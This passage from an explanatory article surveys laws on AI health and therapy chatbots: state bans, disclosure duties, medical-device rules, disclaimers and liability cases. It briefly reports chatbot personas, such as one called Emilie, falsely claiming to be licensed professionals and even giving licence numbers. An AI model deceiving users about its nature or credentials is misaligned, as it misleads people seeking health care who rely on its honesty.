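Other states have gone furthest on mental health. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. The laws it calls bans differ considerably. Illinois prohibits offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, while Nevada's law also restricts what a company may claim about its system. Utah and New York allow such chatbots but require them to disclose that they are not human.

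The European Union's AI Act has a general rule for every kind of chatbot, in force since August 2026. It doesn't mention medical licences.

| Law | Who must comply | Main duty | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois therapy law (2025) | Anyone offering therapy to the public | Don't provide or advertise AI therapy without a licensed professional | $10,000 per violation |
| Nevada AB 406 (2025) | Companies that provide AI systems | Don't claim that the system is a therapist or can provide mental health care | $15,000 per violation |
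| Utah HB 452 (2025) | Suppliers of mental health chatbots | Disclose that the chatbot is an AI before first use, after a week's absence, and whenever a user asks | $2,500 per violation |
| New York companion law (2025) | Operators of companion chatbots | Tell users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours | $15,000 per day |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of AI systems that interact with people | Tell people that they are dealing with an AI, by the first interaction, unless it is obvious | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

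Under the European exception, a company could argue that nobody mistakes ChatGPT for a person. That would be much harder to argue for Emilie.

### Whether "not medical advice" protects a company

A disclaimer can affect whether regulators treat software as a medical device. In both the United States and the European Union, that classification depends on what the product is for. Makers of medical devices usually have to show that they are safe before selling them.

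The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a product's intended use by objective intent. Evidence of that intent includes the company's statements, the product's design and how the company distributes it, so a disclaimer such as "not intended for diagnosis" is only one piece of evidence. In July 2025, the FDA told the wearables company WHOOP that its blood pressure feature was a medical device despite its disclaimers, because estimating blood pressure is so closely tied to diagnosing high blood pressure. The agency relaxed its general approach in January 2026, with guidance that treats some blood pressure wearables as wellness products.

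European law gives more weight to the maker's own description. The EU's medical device regulation defines a product's intended purpose by its label, its instructions, its advertising and the maker's clinical evaluation. In *Brain Products v BioSemi* (2012), the EU's highest court held that equipment that records brain activity is a medical device only if the maker intends it for a medical purpose. A sincere disclaimer can therefore keep a product outside the rules, but a company can't rely on a disclaimer in its terms of use if its advertisements invite people to use the product to diagnose a rash.

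A company can reasonably claim that a chatbot that also drafts cover letters isn't meant for diagnosis. That claim gets weaker as the company adds features that read medical records and interpret new lab results, even if the disclaimer stays the same.

Courts have said little about disclaimers on chatbots' medical answers, but two decisions outside medicine differ on whether companies are liable for a chatbot's false statements. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim by a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The court relied partly on ChatGPT's warnings about errors, and the journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong answer about refunds, although the correct policy was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal saw no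 reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

A warning bears directly on a defamation claim, which depends partly on whether a reader would take the statement as fact. If someone is hurt after following bad advice, a court would probably ask instead whether the company took reasonable care. A visible warning could count in the company's favour, but it is weak evidence of care if users routinely skip it and the chatbot then gives a dangerous dosing schedule.

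In the European Union, a new product liability directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, and a company can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person. It is less clear that bad advice makes a chatbot defective, since its answers can look a lot like health tips in a newspaper. In a 2021 case under the old directive, the EU's highest court held that a health tip didn't make a newspaper a defective product, even though it told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes.

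A disclaimer helps to rebut a charge of practising without a licence if the chatbot is accused of posing as a doctor, but not if it is accused of diagnosing someone.

### How often a chatbot has to say it

None of these laws requires a chatbot to write "I'm not a doctor" in every answer. California's AB 489 bans giving a false impression of a chatbot's status, so a chatbot can say nothing about its status if nobody would be misled. Among the disclosure rules, the EU requires a notice by the first interaction, New York requires it again every three hours, and California's clinics can meet their duty in a chat by keeping a notice on the screen.

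Utah's duty to answer truthfully when asked would address Emilie's false claim most directly. Character.AI has said that its chats carry a notice that the characters aren't real people, with extra wording for those presented as doctors or therapists. But a character that gives a licence number when asked directly contradicts that fixed notice. The persona audit described earlier suggests that instructing a chatbot to answer such questions honestly often works, so this duty seems easy to meet.

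Lawmakers could go further and require the disclaimer in every medical answer, as Sharma and colleagues recommend. Regulators could enforce this easily, since searching for a sentence is far simpler than judging whether a hedge was strong enough. But the disclaimer probably wouldn't have helped either patient in the case reports, because both knew they were using ChatGPT. The man with double vision, who had a doctor but didn't follow his instructions, needed an answer that mentioned stroke.
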